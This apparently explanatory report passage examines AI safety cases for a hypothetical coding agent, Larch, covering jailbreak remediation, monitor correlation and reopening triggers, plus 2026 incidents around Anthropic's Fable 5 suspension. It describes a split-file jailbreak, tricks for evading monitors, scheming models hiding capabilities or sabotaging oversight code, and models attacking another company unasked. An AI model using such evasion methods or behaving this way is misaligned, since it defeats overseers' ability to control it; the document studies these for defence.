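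Blocking the jailbreak would not end the danger from such attacks either, because a flaw that somebody uses Larch to find in another company's software remains until that company repairs it. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in software vulnerability research, found that repairs usually take months. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to software vendors, the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Attackers are much faster. Among flaws they were known to have used within 90 days of the public record, the median delay was two to five days in each year from 2022.

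Neither figure has changed much since AI tools arrived, so there is little sign yet that attackers in general have sped up as the Drupal team did. Some vendors now fix flaws faster. In 2026, Google's Chrome team took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix flaws reported by outsiders, and 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's disclosure window for serious flaws from 90 days to 30. A month is therefore a demanding deadline for repairing ordinary software, but it is far too long to leave a jailbroken coding agent unfixed. The developer of an AI service has the advantage that it can update a guard on its own servers without waiting for millions of customers to install anything.

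The grace period is even less useful for Larch's misbehaviour branch. Larch can delete data or copy a file in seconds, so the developer has to rely on blocking such actions before they run.

### Jailbreaks that never start the clock

All these calculations assume that the developer learns of the jailbreak. If a small group keeps a jailbreak secret, the grace period may never begin.

Outside researchers could help, but many have nowhere to report what they find. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that most of those routes required a confidentiality agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak,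 with evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave work in this field and want developers to open more reporting channels, so they are not neutral, but their complaint is specific.

Some attackers do not need to find a jailbreak. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) describes Kriminal.ai, a chatbot that advertises itself to criminals as having no filters. The security firm ThreatDown found that the service had no model of its own and rented access to a mainstream one, which ThreatDown linked to Grok. Customers of such a service spend money instead of time, so a risk model that measures evasion only in days could badly overestimate how hard it is. A red team that follows the second policy would have to monitor these services too.

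A developer can also receive more reports than it can handle. If attackers find five universal jailbreaks in Larch each month and the team can repair four, the backlog grows by one a month. After a year, 12 are waiting, and a new one waits three months. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) models the same problem for organisations that repair software, and adds that overloaded staff become worse at judging which reports are urgent. The one-month promise therefore needs to state the maximum number of jailbreaks the developer expects at once, since Clymer and colleagues simulate only one.

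### Developers that hesitate

Policy 3 also requires a company to withdraw a product that may be earning billions. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists reasons it might hesitate, including lost revenue, legal trouble, damage to its reputation and fear of losing customers to a less careful rival. The paper notes that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. Neither had been available long enough for other businesses to depend on it. Larch's subscribers may rely on it throughout the working day, and a sudden shutdown could break their own products.

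The example safety case's only evidence that the developer will correct problems within a month is the policy requiring it. A reviewer would also want to know who can order a restriction, whether that person's bonus depends on sales, and what happened the last time one was needed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers listen to outside testers but dispute how serious the findings are, set their own timetables for fixes, and do not guarantee that they will act.

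O'Brien and colleagues suggest preparing in advance to make withdrawal less disruptive. A developer can reserve the right in its contracts to restrict access, and agree on a fallback with customers whose work affects safety, such as an older model, other software or human staff. It can also keep a list of trusted customers who retain access when everyone else is cut off. But in one of their scenarios, the developer has to cut off trusted customers too, because attackers could hack into their accounts.

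### Ways to respond faster

Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers practise their response before release. A useful drill for Larch would begin with a tester secretly using a new jailbreak. The developer would then time how long its staff took to notice it, confirm it, decide what to do and restrict access. If everyone knew about the drill beforehand, it would test only the last steps. Meeting the deadline in ten drills in a row would be much better evidence than a written promise, but it would only show with 95% confidence that the developer misses the deadline up to 26% of the time (1 − 0.05^(1/10)).

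Drills would probably show that people take longer to make decisions than to carry them out. Suppose it takes two hours to notice a jailbreak, one to confirm it, three to reach an executive and one to restrict access. If the on-call engineer already has the authority to act, the total falls from seven hours to about four. SC Media's commentator argues for the same arrangement in ordinary security work, and for measuring the time taken to reduce the risk as well as the time taken to install the permanent fix. Larch's safety case could set a deadline for each. The developer might have an hour to switch off Larch's ability to write exploits, then a day or two to train the guard properly.

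For still faster threats, the restriction has to be automatic. O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic triggers where a system can fail rapidly, and human decisions where a case needs careful thought or the monitors have missed something. Nuclear reactors and stock exchanges already have automatic shutoffs. But automatic triggers can cause false alarms, and one every 1,000 hours would mean about nine a year. Subscribers might tolerate that if they lost one risky feature for an hour each time, but not if Larch went offline completely. Attackers could also set off the trigger to disrupt the service. A narrow automatic restriction, with people deciding on anything broader, seems the most workable compromise.

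Usage limits can slow attackers before anyone notices them. In the uplift model, a cap of two risky requests a day would lower Q and stretch the 20 days of work to 50. But an attacker with three accounts would need less than 20 days, so the cap works only with good identity checks. For Larch, it would also be hard to tell which of several hundred coding steps to count.

Staged release, in which the developer gives the product to a few users first, limits how many people can exploit a jailbreak in the early weeks. It is less useful for finding jailbreaks. If Larch went to 1% of its users and they accounted for 1% of the 50,000 hours of attacks a month, they would spend 500 hours a month attacking it. At one universal jailbreak per 10,000 hours, the developer could expect them to find one every 20 months. If they found none during the first stage, the developer would learn almost nothing about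 the full release, especially if the first users were trusted customers.

Developers have begun to agree on how to grade jailbreaks, which could help them set different deadlines for different threats. Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks has five levels and four factors. Two of the factors concern speed: how much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The draft sets no deadlines. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on a similar proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to publish how long each developer takes to fix jailbreaks. A reviewer could then compare a developer's promised grace period with its record.

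None of these measures is reliably fast enough to stop an attack that takes an hour. The remaining option is to keep the capabilities that enable the fastest attacks away from most users. Anthropic expects to block Fable 5 from high-risk security work, such as developing exploits, until it can limit that work to people it has reason to trust. But the block relies partly on classifiers, which a universal jailbreak could defeat. Removing the knowledge from the model would avoid this problem, but Clymer and colleagues describe the existing methods for doing so as fragile. Larch also needs much of the same software knowledge as an attacker to do its job.

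## What reopens a safety case and how the argument is revised

Switching off the feature that a jailbreak exploits may stop the immediate harm, but Larch's safety case still contains the false claim that outsiders cannot get dangerous help from Larch. Before restoring the feature, the developer has to work out which other claims depended on this one and what new evidence could support them. It should also decide in advance which events start this work, because a company that wants to keep selling its product can usually find a reason to call a new problem minor.

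### Triggers and validity limits

A trigger is an event specified in advance that obliges the developer to reassess its safety case. A validity limit marks where the case stops applying, for example at the next version of the model. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) looked for both in a case that Google DeepMind published in 2025.

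That case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. The company extended the argument to the model's "immediate successors" within four months. Barrett and colleagues call this limit informal, because nothing measurable defines it. They recommend validity limits based on the model version, the deployment and the model's capabilities, together with four triggers:

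- The developer updates the model.
- Continuing evaluations detect a jump in its capabilities.
- The developer changes the scope of the deployment, for example by giving the model to new users.
- New information arrives about threats, such as a technique that attackers have started to use.

Google DeepMind's safety case would weaken as the company made its models more useful, rather than through wear or neglect as most safety cases do. Developers work hard to improve planning, situational awareness and understanding of other people's beliefs because these abilities make a model more useful, but a scheming model would need them too. Barrett and colleagues therefore want the developer to explain what observed behaviour would end the case.

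A jump in capabilities may also escape detection. A model that became good enough at stealth could hide this ability during testing, and the trigger would never fire. An expiry date would still reopen the safety case, so it is worth having even if the choice of four months is fairly arbitrary.

The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on a deployment or written it as research. An informal limit is easier to excuse in a research paper. But the limit leaves little time to act on a review like theirs, which took six people about a day a week over three months. If they had started on the day the case came out, they would have finished with one month of its validity left.

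The triggers for reopening Larch's safety case need to be numerical, such as Larch completing 20% more of the exploit-writing tasks than the version the red team attacked. Managers could disagree about whether a vaguer trigger, such as "a jump in capabilities", has been met. The triggers should also cover changes by suppliers. If Larch's monitor runs on another company's model, an update by that company could change the monitor's miss rate even if Larch's developer changes nothing.

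### Indicators tied to claims

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose a template for systems that keep changing, which they call the continuous-evolution pattern. The top claim is that the system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports it in four ways:

1. It makes the update through a formal change-control procedure, with a way to roll back.
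2. It runs regression tests, which repeat old tests on the new version, and finds no statistically significant decline in safety.
3. It tracks safety performance indicators and keeps them within bounds that it declared beforehand.
4. It keeps a record of who checked and approved the revised safety case.

Each claim about scope carries a version number, and each piece of evidence carries a date and a link to earlier versions. Each indicator belongs to a particular claim, so a bad reading tells the developer which part of the argument is in trouble. For Larch, the links might look like this:

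- For the claim that the monitor works as well as it did in the control test, the developer counts how many planted harmful actions it misses each week.
- For the claim that reviewers keep up, it tracks the age of the oldest flag awaiting review.
- For the claim that attackers are no better than the red team, it counts the universal jailbreaks that outsiders find each month.
- For the claim that Larch has the same tools, a script compares Larch's permissions each day with the list in the safety case.

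Tighter bounds detect a real change sooner but cause more false alarms. Suppose the developer plants 100 harmful actions a week and the monitor's true miss rate is 1%. If the trigger is three misses in a week, chance alone will set it off about four times a year. Raising the trigger to four misses reduces this to about once a year. If the miss rate then rose to 5%, the first weekly test would have a 74% chance of revealing it, but a rise to 2% would take about seven weeks on average to detect. The developer could shorten that delay by planting more actions or combining several weeks' results.

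The second support in the template is weaker than it sounds, because a small test rarely finds a statistically significant decline. If the old monitor missed three of 300 planted actions and the new one missed nine, the difference would not be significant at the usual 5% level. A developer could therefore pass more easily by running fewer tests. The developer should instead state the largest increase in the miss rate it would accept and show that the real increase is smaller. To show that a miss rate of 1% has risen by no more than half a percentage point, it would need roughly 3,000 planted actions for each version. Lee and colleagues use a margin of this kind in a different template, for comparing an AI system with whatever it replaces. Their only case study, of an AI system that helps to score government tenders, also uses that template, so they have not yet shown the continuous-evolution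 pattern in practice.

### Which evidence an event affects

After a trigger, the developer needs to know which of its test results it can still use. In a combined case, it has to check both kinds of evidence, even when the event seems to concern only one.

| Event | Adversarial-testing evidence | Control evidence | What to retest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow jailbreak, for one kind of request | Fails for that kind of request | Usually stands | The guard, on variants of the jailbreak |
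| Universal jailbreak | Fails for the whole class of requests | Stands unless the same trick fools the internal monitor | The guard, then the internal monitor |
| Newly seen model behaviour | Stands unless users can provoke the behaviour | Fails if the red team never tried the behaviour | The monitor, on planted examples |
| Model update | Out of date | Out of date | Old attacks and old control tests, on the new model |
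| New tool | Out of date for anything the tool makes possible | Out of date for anything the tool makes possible | Sessions that use the tool |
| Retrained monitor | Stands unless the monitor also screens subscribers | The measured miss rate no longer applies | Miss rate and false alarms |
| Review backlog | Test results stand, but bans and repairs come late | The miss rate stands, but reviewers no longer act in time | Time from flag to verdict |

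Model updates require the most work of these events. Barrett and colleagues warn that evidence about one version is not guaranteed to apply to the next unless the developer controls its changes and tests for their effects. Larch's developer cannot repeat 3,000 hours of red-teaming for every small update, so it needs a rule for when regression tests are enough. The rule might allow regression tests alone for a change to the tone of Larch's answers, but require new red-teaming whenever the developer retrains Larch on code.

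A retrained monitor is easy to overlook as a reason to reopen a safety case, because retraining is meant to improve the monitor. But routine changes can do great damage. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Barrett and colleagues cite both cases to show that severe harm does not require stealth. The cases also show why a developer that updates its monitor every 24 hours should send each update to a small share of traffic first and be able to reverse it within minutes.

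### One revision from start to finish

Suppose a reviewer finds that a subscriber has used Larch to build a working cyberattack. The subscriber asked for the code in several files, each of which looked harmless, and then had Larch join them. The trick works on most of the red team's test requests, so it is a universal jailbreak.

The developer first contains the problem. The on-call engineer bans the account and limits Larch to working on one file at a time for subscribers. The engineer also suspends the 30-day deletion of stored conversations, where the customer's contract and the law allow, because they may contain evidence for every later step.

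Staff then rate the severity based on how much harmful help the jailbreak gives and how easily others could copy it, much as in Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks. The rating determines the deadlines and who makes the decisions. A search of the stored conversations finds that 14 accounts used the trick, and that the first did so 19 days ago.

The developer can now estimate whether it has already broken its own limit. In the earlier example, Larch normally ran at half the yearly limit on risk. If the jailbreak multiplied that rate by m for 19 days, the year's total, as a share of the limit, would be

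0.5 × 346/365 + 0.5m × 19/365

This exceeds 1 if m is above about 20. If the jailbreak made the risk ten times higher, the top claim could still be true for the year. If it made the risk a hundred times higher, the year's total would be about three times the limit, and no repair could bring it down. The developer would have to admit the claim had failed and argue only about the remaining months.

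Staff need to know which assumption broke before they can find the claims that relied on it. Lee and colleagues describe a root-cause argument for this, in which the developer tests rival explanations by experiment and shows that its repair removes the cause. The engineers have two explanations for why the guard missed the attack. It may read only one file at a time, or it may treat files labelled as tests as safe. When the engineers remove the labels, the guard still misses the attack, but when they give it all the files at once, it catches the attack. The broken assumption was therefore that harmful work would be visible within a single file.

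All three branches relied on something that has now failed:

- In the misuse branch, the red team's clean result no longer supports the claim that outsiders cannot get dangerous help.
- In the misbehaviour branch, the internal monitor also reads one file at a time. The engineers plant 100 acts of sabotage, each split across several files, and the monitor misses 40.
- In the monitoring-and-correction branch, the developer had promised to notice a universal jailbreak within a day, and it took 19.

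The developer next withdraws or weakens these claims. With the one-file restriction in place, it can still claim that Larch will not assemble a finished attack for anybody. But a skilled person could request the pieces and join them by hand, so the developer has to withdraw its claim about skilled attackers. The top claim also covers skilled attackers, so the developer no longer has a valid case for serving people it cannot identify. It therefore limits Larch to verified customers. Inside the company, it stops using Larch to work on the code that trains and tests new models.

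New evidence has to address the broken assumption directly. The developer builds a guard and a monitor that read all the files in a session, and tests each on several hundred new variants of the trick. It also hires a red team, which attacks the new guard for 200 hours and finds no universal jailbreak. By the 3/H rule, this limits the rate of finding one to 0.015 per hour, a bound 15 times weaker than the original 0.001. The old 3,000 hours of red-teaming no longer count, so restoring the original bound would take the same ten people another seven weeks.

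The developer retests the claims that the repair may have affected. It replays old jailbreaks, runs ordinary coding requests to count false alarms, and repeats the original control tests with the new monitor. A monitor that reads whole sessions will give different scores from one that reads single files, so the old threshold of 0.8 may be far too high or too low.

Finally, the developer restores access one permission at a time, starting with those whose supporting claims have the most new evidence. Verified customers might get multi-file work back after nine days, while other subscribers wait until the seven weeks of red-teaming are over. Larch regains access to the training code only when the monitor has passed its control tests. Somebody who did not design the repair should approve each stage, and the revised safety case gets a new version number with a note of what changed and why.

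OpenAI has published a plan that covers some of this procedure. Under the plan, staff rate an incident's severity, contain it, find its root cause, scope and impact, and then work on longer-term solutions. The plan does not describe how they would trace an incident to the claims it undermines, although OpenAI lists a serious incident among the events that could require a new risk assessment.

### When both branches fail together

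In the Larch example, one trick defeated both the guard and the internal monitor. A developer that kept its misuse and misbehaviour arguments in separate documents, with separate teams, might have repaired the guard and never tested the monitor.

A repair to one branch of the argument can also affect the other. Retraining Larch to refuse split-up requests would have produced a new model, and the control tests on the old one would have been out of date. Updating the guard avoids this problem, which is another reason to prefer it, but a new guard can produce more flags than the reviewers can handle. Larch's six reviewers can read 500 flags a day, and the AI reviewer leaves them about 200. If a new rule against misuse adds 400, the queue grows by about 100 a day, and flags for internal sabotage may be delayed behind flags on subscribers' homework.

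Sharing matters most when the developer relies on two monitors to catch what either would miss. Suppose that a harmful action has to get past a classifier that misses 1% of such actions and a second monitor that misses 5%. If the two fail independently, the share that gets past both is

0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, or 0.05%

If they do not, the share can be as high as 1%, which happens when every action that fools the classifier also fools the second monitor. For cases in between, let p₁ and p₂ be the two miss rates and ρ the correlation between the misses. The joint miss rate is then

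p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Even a correlation of 0.1 gives about 0.27%, more than five times the figure for independent monitors. Two monitors could easily be this correlated if they use the same base model or were trained on the same examples.

To detect correlation between the monitors' misses, the developer has to run the actions that the classifier missed through the second monitor, because testing each monitor separately would not reveal it. Out of 10,000 planted actions, about 100 should get past the classifier. If the monitors are independent, about five of those will also get past the second monitor. If 60 do, the joint miss rate is 0.6%, and the safety case has to be updated with that figure. The 1% ceiling on the joint miss rate holds only while each monitor works as well as it did in its test. For example, if both monitors read the same log and it stops recording, both will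 miss every action.

Larch itself may be part of the shared machinery. Barrett and colleagues point out that when AI systems help write the code for the monitors, evaluations and logs that oversee AI, a misaligned model could attack that oversight. If Larch helped write the repaired monitor, the repair relies on Larch behaving well, which a control argument may not assume. The developer would need people, or a different model that it has better reason to trust, to write or at least check that code.

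Misuse and misbehaviour can also combine in a single event. Barrett and colleagues note that Google DeepMind's framework assesses misuse and misalignment as separate categories and does not cover harm that needs both. For example, a subscriber might jailbreak a model that was already disposed to escape its restrictions, and each could supply something the other lacked. Larch's adversarial tests did not cover a model that helps the attacker, and its control tests did not cover a model with an outside accomplice. The developer could add a test in which one red team plays both the attacker and the misaligned model.

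### When patching has to stop

Once a safeguard has needed enough repairs, that history is evidence against it. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) proposes a procedure that takes this into account. A blue team explains why its control measures are sufficient. A red team describes a way around them and proposes a test. A judge decides whether the attack is fair and serious enough to matter, and then whether the measures have passed the test. The red team can keep proposing attacks after release, and the judge can pause or restrict the deployment, either immediately or once a test has confirmed the threat.

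In one example, the blue team uses one model to monitor another. The red team gets past the monitor with known jailbreaks, so the blue team retrains it. The red team then uses encoded text, and the blue team retrains it again. When the red team proposes a third trick, based on role-play, the blue team offers to retrain the monitor once more, but the judge decides that this pattern will probably continue. The blue team gets one month to find a defence against the whole pattern. If it fails, it has to make a safety case that does not rely on this monitor.

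The judge in the example relies on an impression, but Larch's developer could use its allowance for lapses to set a rule in advance. By the earlier arithmetic, jailbreaks that make the risk a hundred times higher can last for about 88 hours in total over the year. If the developer needs two days to notice and repair each one, a second jailbreak would exceed the limit. If it expects two a month, it has to notice and repair each one in under four hours. A developer that cannot work this quickly needs to stop relying on patches, even if each patch works well.

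The trend in how many jailbreaks the red team finds also helps indicate how many remain. Suppose the team spends 500 hours testing the guard after each round of repairs. Finding six, three and then one would suggest that the patches are leaving fewer jailbreaks to find, while finding three, three and then four would suggest that many remain. With numbers this small, either pattern could be luck, so the trend is a better reason to stop early than to continue past the limit.

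When patching stops, the developer can still offer Larch under a different safety argument. It could limit Larch to customers whose identity it has checked, remove the tool that makes the attacks dangerous, or require human approval before certain actions. It would then have to test these measures, since the evidence for the old safeguard mostly doesn't apply to them. If a system is unreleased, waiting a month for a lasting solution costs only money. Larch is already in use, so the judge would also have to restrict it during that month.

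The judge's earlier rulings also need triggers for reopening them. In another example from Balesni and colleagues, the red team proposes to fine-tune the model until it can evade a detector that reads its internal activity. The judge rejects this as unfair because other controls would prevent the model from fine-tuning itself. If Larch's developer later allowed Larch to start training jobs, that reason would no longer hold, and the red team should run the excluded attack.

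Balesni and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested the procedure extensively. They also consider the incentives an open problem, because a red team that wants an early release has a reason not to search hard for flaws. They suggest paying the red team partly for the flaws it finds, including outsiders in it, and tying the blue team's bonuses to incidents in later years. The judge's incentives matter just as much, since a judge who reports to the head of sales would probably allow a fourth patch.

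### Who has to update, and when

In Europe, the nearest legal equivalent to a revised safety case is an updated Model Report, in which a developer documents its assessment of a model's risks. These reports come from the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary text from July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls that chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the Code or in some other way. According to *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a guide on the explanatory website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, the underlying rules applied from August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later. Enforcement can include demanding access to a model or recalling it.

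The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) commits signatories to recognising "the importance of continuously assessing" whether their mitigations work. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes the resulting cycle, in which a developer runs lighter evaluations at suitable trigger points, does a full risk assessment before release, monitors the model in use, and repeats the full assessment before updating the Model Report.

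The Code is most exact about serious incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the developer must submit a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The developer must include the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause and the corrective actions. These are most of the facts the developer would need to revise a safety case, although a jailbreak that reviewers catch before anyone is harmed might not count as a serious incident.

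As Stelling and colleagues explain, California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing risk that covers internal use as well as public products. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. What the law requires of a company therefore depends heavily on what the company chose to promise in its framework.

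OpenAI (2026) wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets both the Code and SB 53. The framework is more specific about updates than the other developers' material discussed here.

| Developer | Event that prompts an update | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for a Model Report under EU law | Reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined" | A decision every six months on whether to update, for the most capable models |
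| OpenAI, for the framework itself | Changes in law, capabilities or safeguards, or incidents elsewhere in the industry | An assessment at least every 12 months, and publication of material changes within 30 days |
| Google DeepMind, for dangerous capabilities | A model reaches an alert threshold in testing | Regular testing, and until the next test the company assumes that new models stay below any threshold the last one did not reach |
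| Anthropic, for its Risk Report | No single event | A new edition expected every three to six months |

OpenAI's examples of events that could undermine a Model Report match several of the triggers that Barrett and colleagues recommend, including further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that raise the risk, and serious incidents. But OpenAI sets no deadline for completing an update to the report after such an event. At its six-monthly check, OpenAI also will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code.

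The first exception fits a combined case badly because attackers can improve, a classifier can fail and a review queue can grow while the model's capabilities stay the same. The duty to respond to an undermined basis would still apply, but only if somebody had noticed the problem. A scheduled check is useful because it does not depend on somebody noticing first. The second exception saves work when a model is about to retire, but if customers keep using the old model after the new one appears, its report may stay out of date.

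Google DeepMind's assumption about models between tests has a similar weakness. It is reasonable if capabilities grow slowly and the alert threshold leaves a wide margin, but a developer that releases a much stronger model soon after a test would be relying on the previous model's test results. Anthropic's schedule at least requires a regular review of the whole argument. Still, if someone found a universal jailbreak the day after publication, the report could leave it out for months unless Anthropic revised it early.

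A December 2025 study by Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks and found a median of 18%. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy scored highest, at 34%. The study found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development, and did not make clear who had the final say. Some had weakened their commitments in later versions. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had learned something or had lowered its standards.

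Stelling and colleagues concede that some discretion may be sensible while the science is uncertain. They also calculate that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion, so uncertainty cannot explain all of the vagueness.

OpenAI's framework appeared after that study and addresses one of its criticisms by promising a public log that justifies each material change. But the language is still discretionary, since OpenAI will update a Model Report "as appropriate" and "may from time to time" run lighter evaluations. A regulator would find it hard to fine a company under SB 53 for deciding that an update was not appropriate. Compliance would be much easier to check if Larch's developer promised that, within five days of confirming a universal jailbreak, it would either publish the revised claim with its new evidence or keep the affected feature switched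 off.

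## Incidents of 2026 that forced changes to safeguards

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to withdraw a system, repair its safeguards and decide when it was safe to resume. Anthropic was responding to a jailbreak, and OpenAI to an attack its own models had made on another company without being asked to. Neither company had published a formal safety case for the system involved, so reading these events as revisions of a safety case is an interpretation. But the companies had made safety claims beforehand, which can be compared with what happened.

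### What Anthropic claimed for Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 was available to the general public, so the argument for releasing it depended on its safeguards.

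According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had attacked those safeguards for thousands of hours in total, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic expected people to find narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one specific behaviour, and thought someone would probably find a universal one eventually, so it also relied on monitoring.

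Anthropic also gave Fable 5 a wide "safety margin", meaning that the classifiers block many requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers is therefore unlikely to reach dangerous material. Many users complained about the refusals.

### The bypass and the suspension

Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. According to the technology news site Techzine, the prompt was reportedly just "fix this code".

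The US government learned of the Amazon report and sent Anthropic an export-control directive on the afternoon of 12 June. The directive took effect immediately and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. Better identity checks might have allowed it to keep the models available to some users.

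Most of the public information about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which disagreed with them. The directive cited national security authorities but did not explain the specific concern, and Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak. Anthropic objected that such a finding should not lead to the recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It argued that applying that standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic did accept that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law.

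Anthropic's better argument is that the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they couldn't get from other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the same exploit demonstration, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor, but admitted that it knew few of the specifics.

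Still, the safeguard did not work entirely as intended. Anthropic later published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should block, and it includes exploit development. In a safety case, "the classifiers block exploit development" and "outsiders cannot get dangerous help that they could not get elsewhere" would be separate claims. The Amazon finding is a defeater for the first claim but, on Anthropic's evidence, not for the second. It also does not contradict the red team's result, because that concerned universal jailbreaks.

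### A new classifier and a second test

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. A blocked request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which many customers bought the model to do.

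The 99% figure applies to one technique, and Anthropic gives no separate figure for variants of the Amazon prompt. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, an updated guard did far better on attacks of the kind it had seen than on new variants. Anthropic also does not report how much false alarms rose, so outsiders cannot tell how much ordinary use the fix blocks.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, did the retest. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A government body's test is stronger evidence than a developer's test of its own repair, although here the developer reported the result. If CAISI also thought highly of the old safeguards, the new classifier may have affected the outcome less than the two weeks of joint review did.

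On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and users regained access on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that Mythos 5 remained limited to the approved organisations.

Anthropic announced several commitments on the same day, without saying whether the government had made any of them a condition. It will give government partners early access to some models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share each new safeguard with them for independent testing. The commitment to share new safeguards is the most useful for a safety case, because someone outside the company would then routinely check repairs.

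### Grading a jailbreak

Much of the dispute was about severity. Anthropic thought the finding trivial, the government treated it as a national security matter, and they had no agreed scale to consult. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available. The top score is for output at the level of a domain expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused.
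- **Breadth** is the number of distinct targets or types of attack for which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone who already knows the technique needs to produce a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work gets zero.

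The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors can raise the resulting level but not lower it. They might raise it if no repair is possible in the near term, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another.

A jailbreak that provides no capability gain is rated CJS-0, regardless of how it would score on the other criteria. On Anthropic's account of its tests, the Amazon technique would be rated CJS-0, even if the prompt really was three words long and easy to guess. That rating may well be right, but Anthropic drafted the scale after the incident, so an independent assessor's score would be more persuasive.

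Capability gain also depends on when someone measures it. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover Log4Shell then would have scored high, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A zero score makes sense when defenders know about the flaw, but it is more troubling when the baseline is other companies' models. If five developers each release a model that can write a certain kind of attack, each can point to the other four and score its own jailbreak at zero, even though the world has become more dangerous. A safety case with an absolute limit on risk, such as Larch's, would need a further argument to use the scale this way.

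The discoverability criterion also has a weakness. A jailbreak that took months of specialist work scores low, but a well-funded group might have one and keep it secret. The option of raising the final level helps only if the developer knows that the group has the jailbreak.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and has opened a programme for researchers to submit cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

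Techzine raised the concern that Anthropic was writing rules for its competitors, and noted that OpenAI was not among the partners. By September, OpenAI said it was working with industry partners on a common rating system, and the Frontier Model Forum has since made the similar proposal that Ferreira described. The idea has spread beyond Anthropic and its partners, but developers of open-weight models in other countries have little reason to adopt it.

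### OpenAI's evaluation and its early warnings

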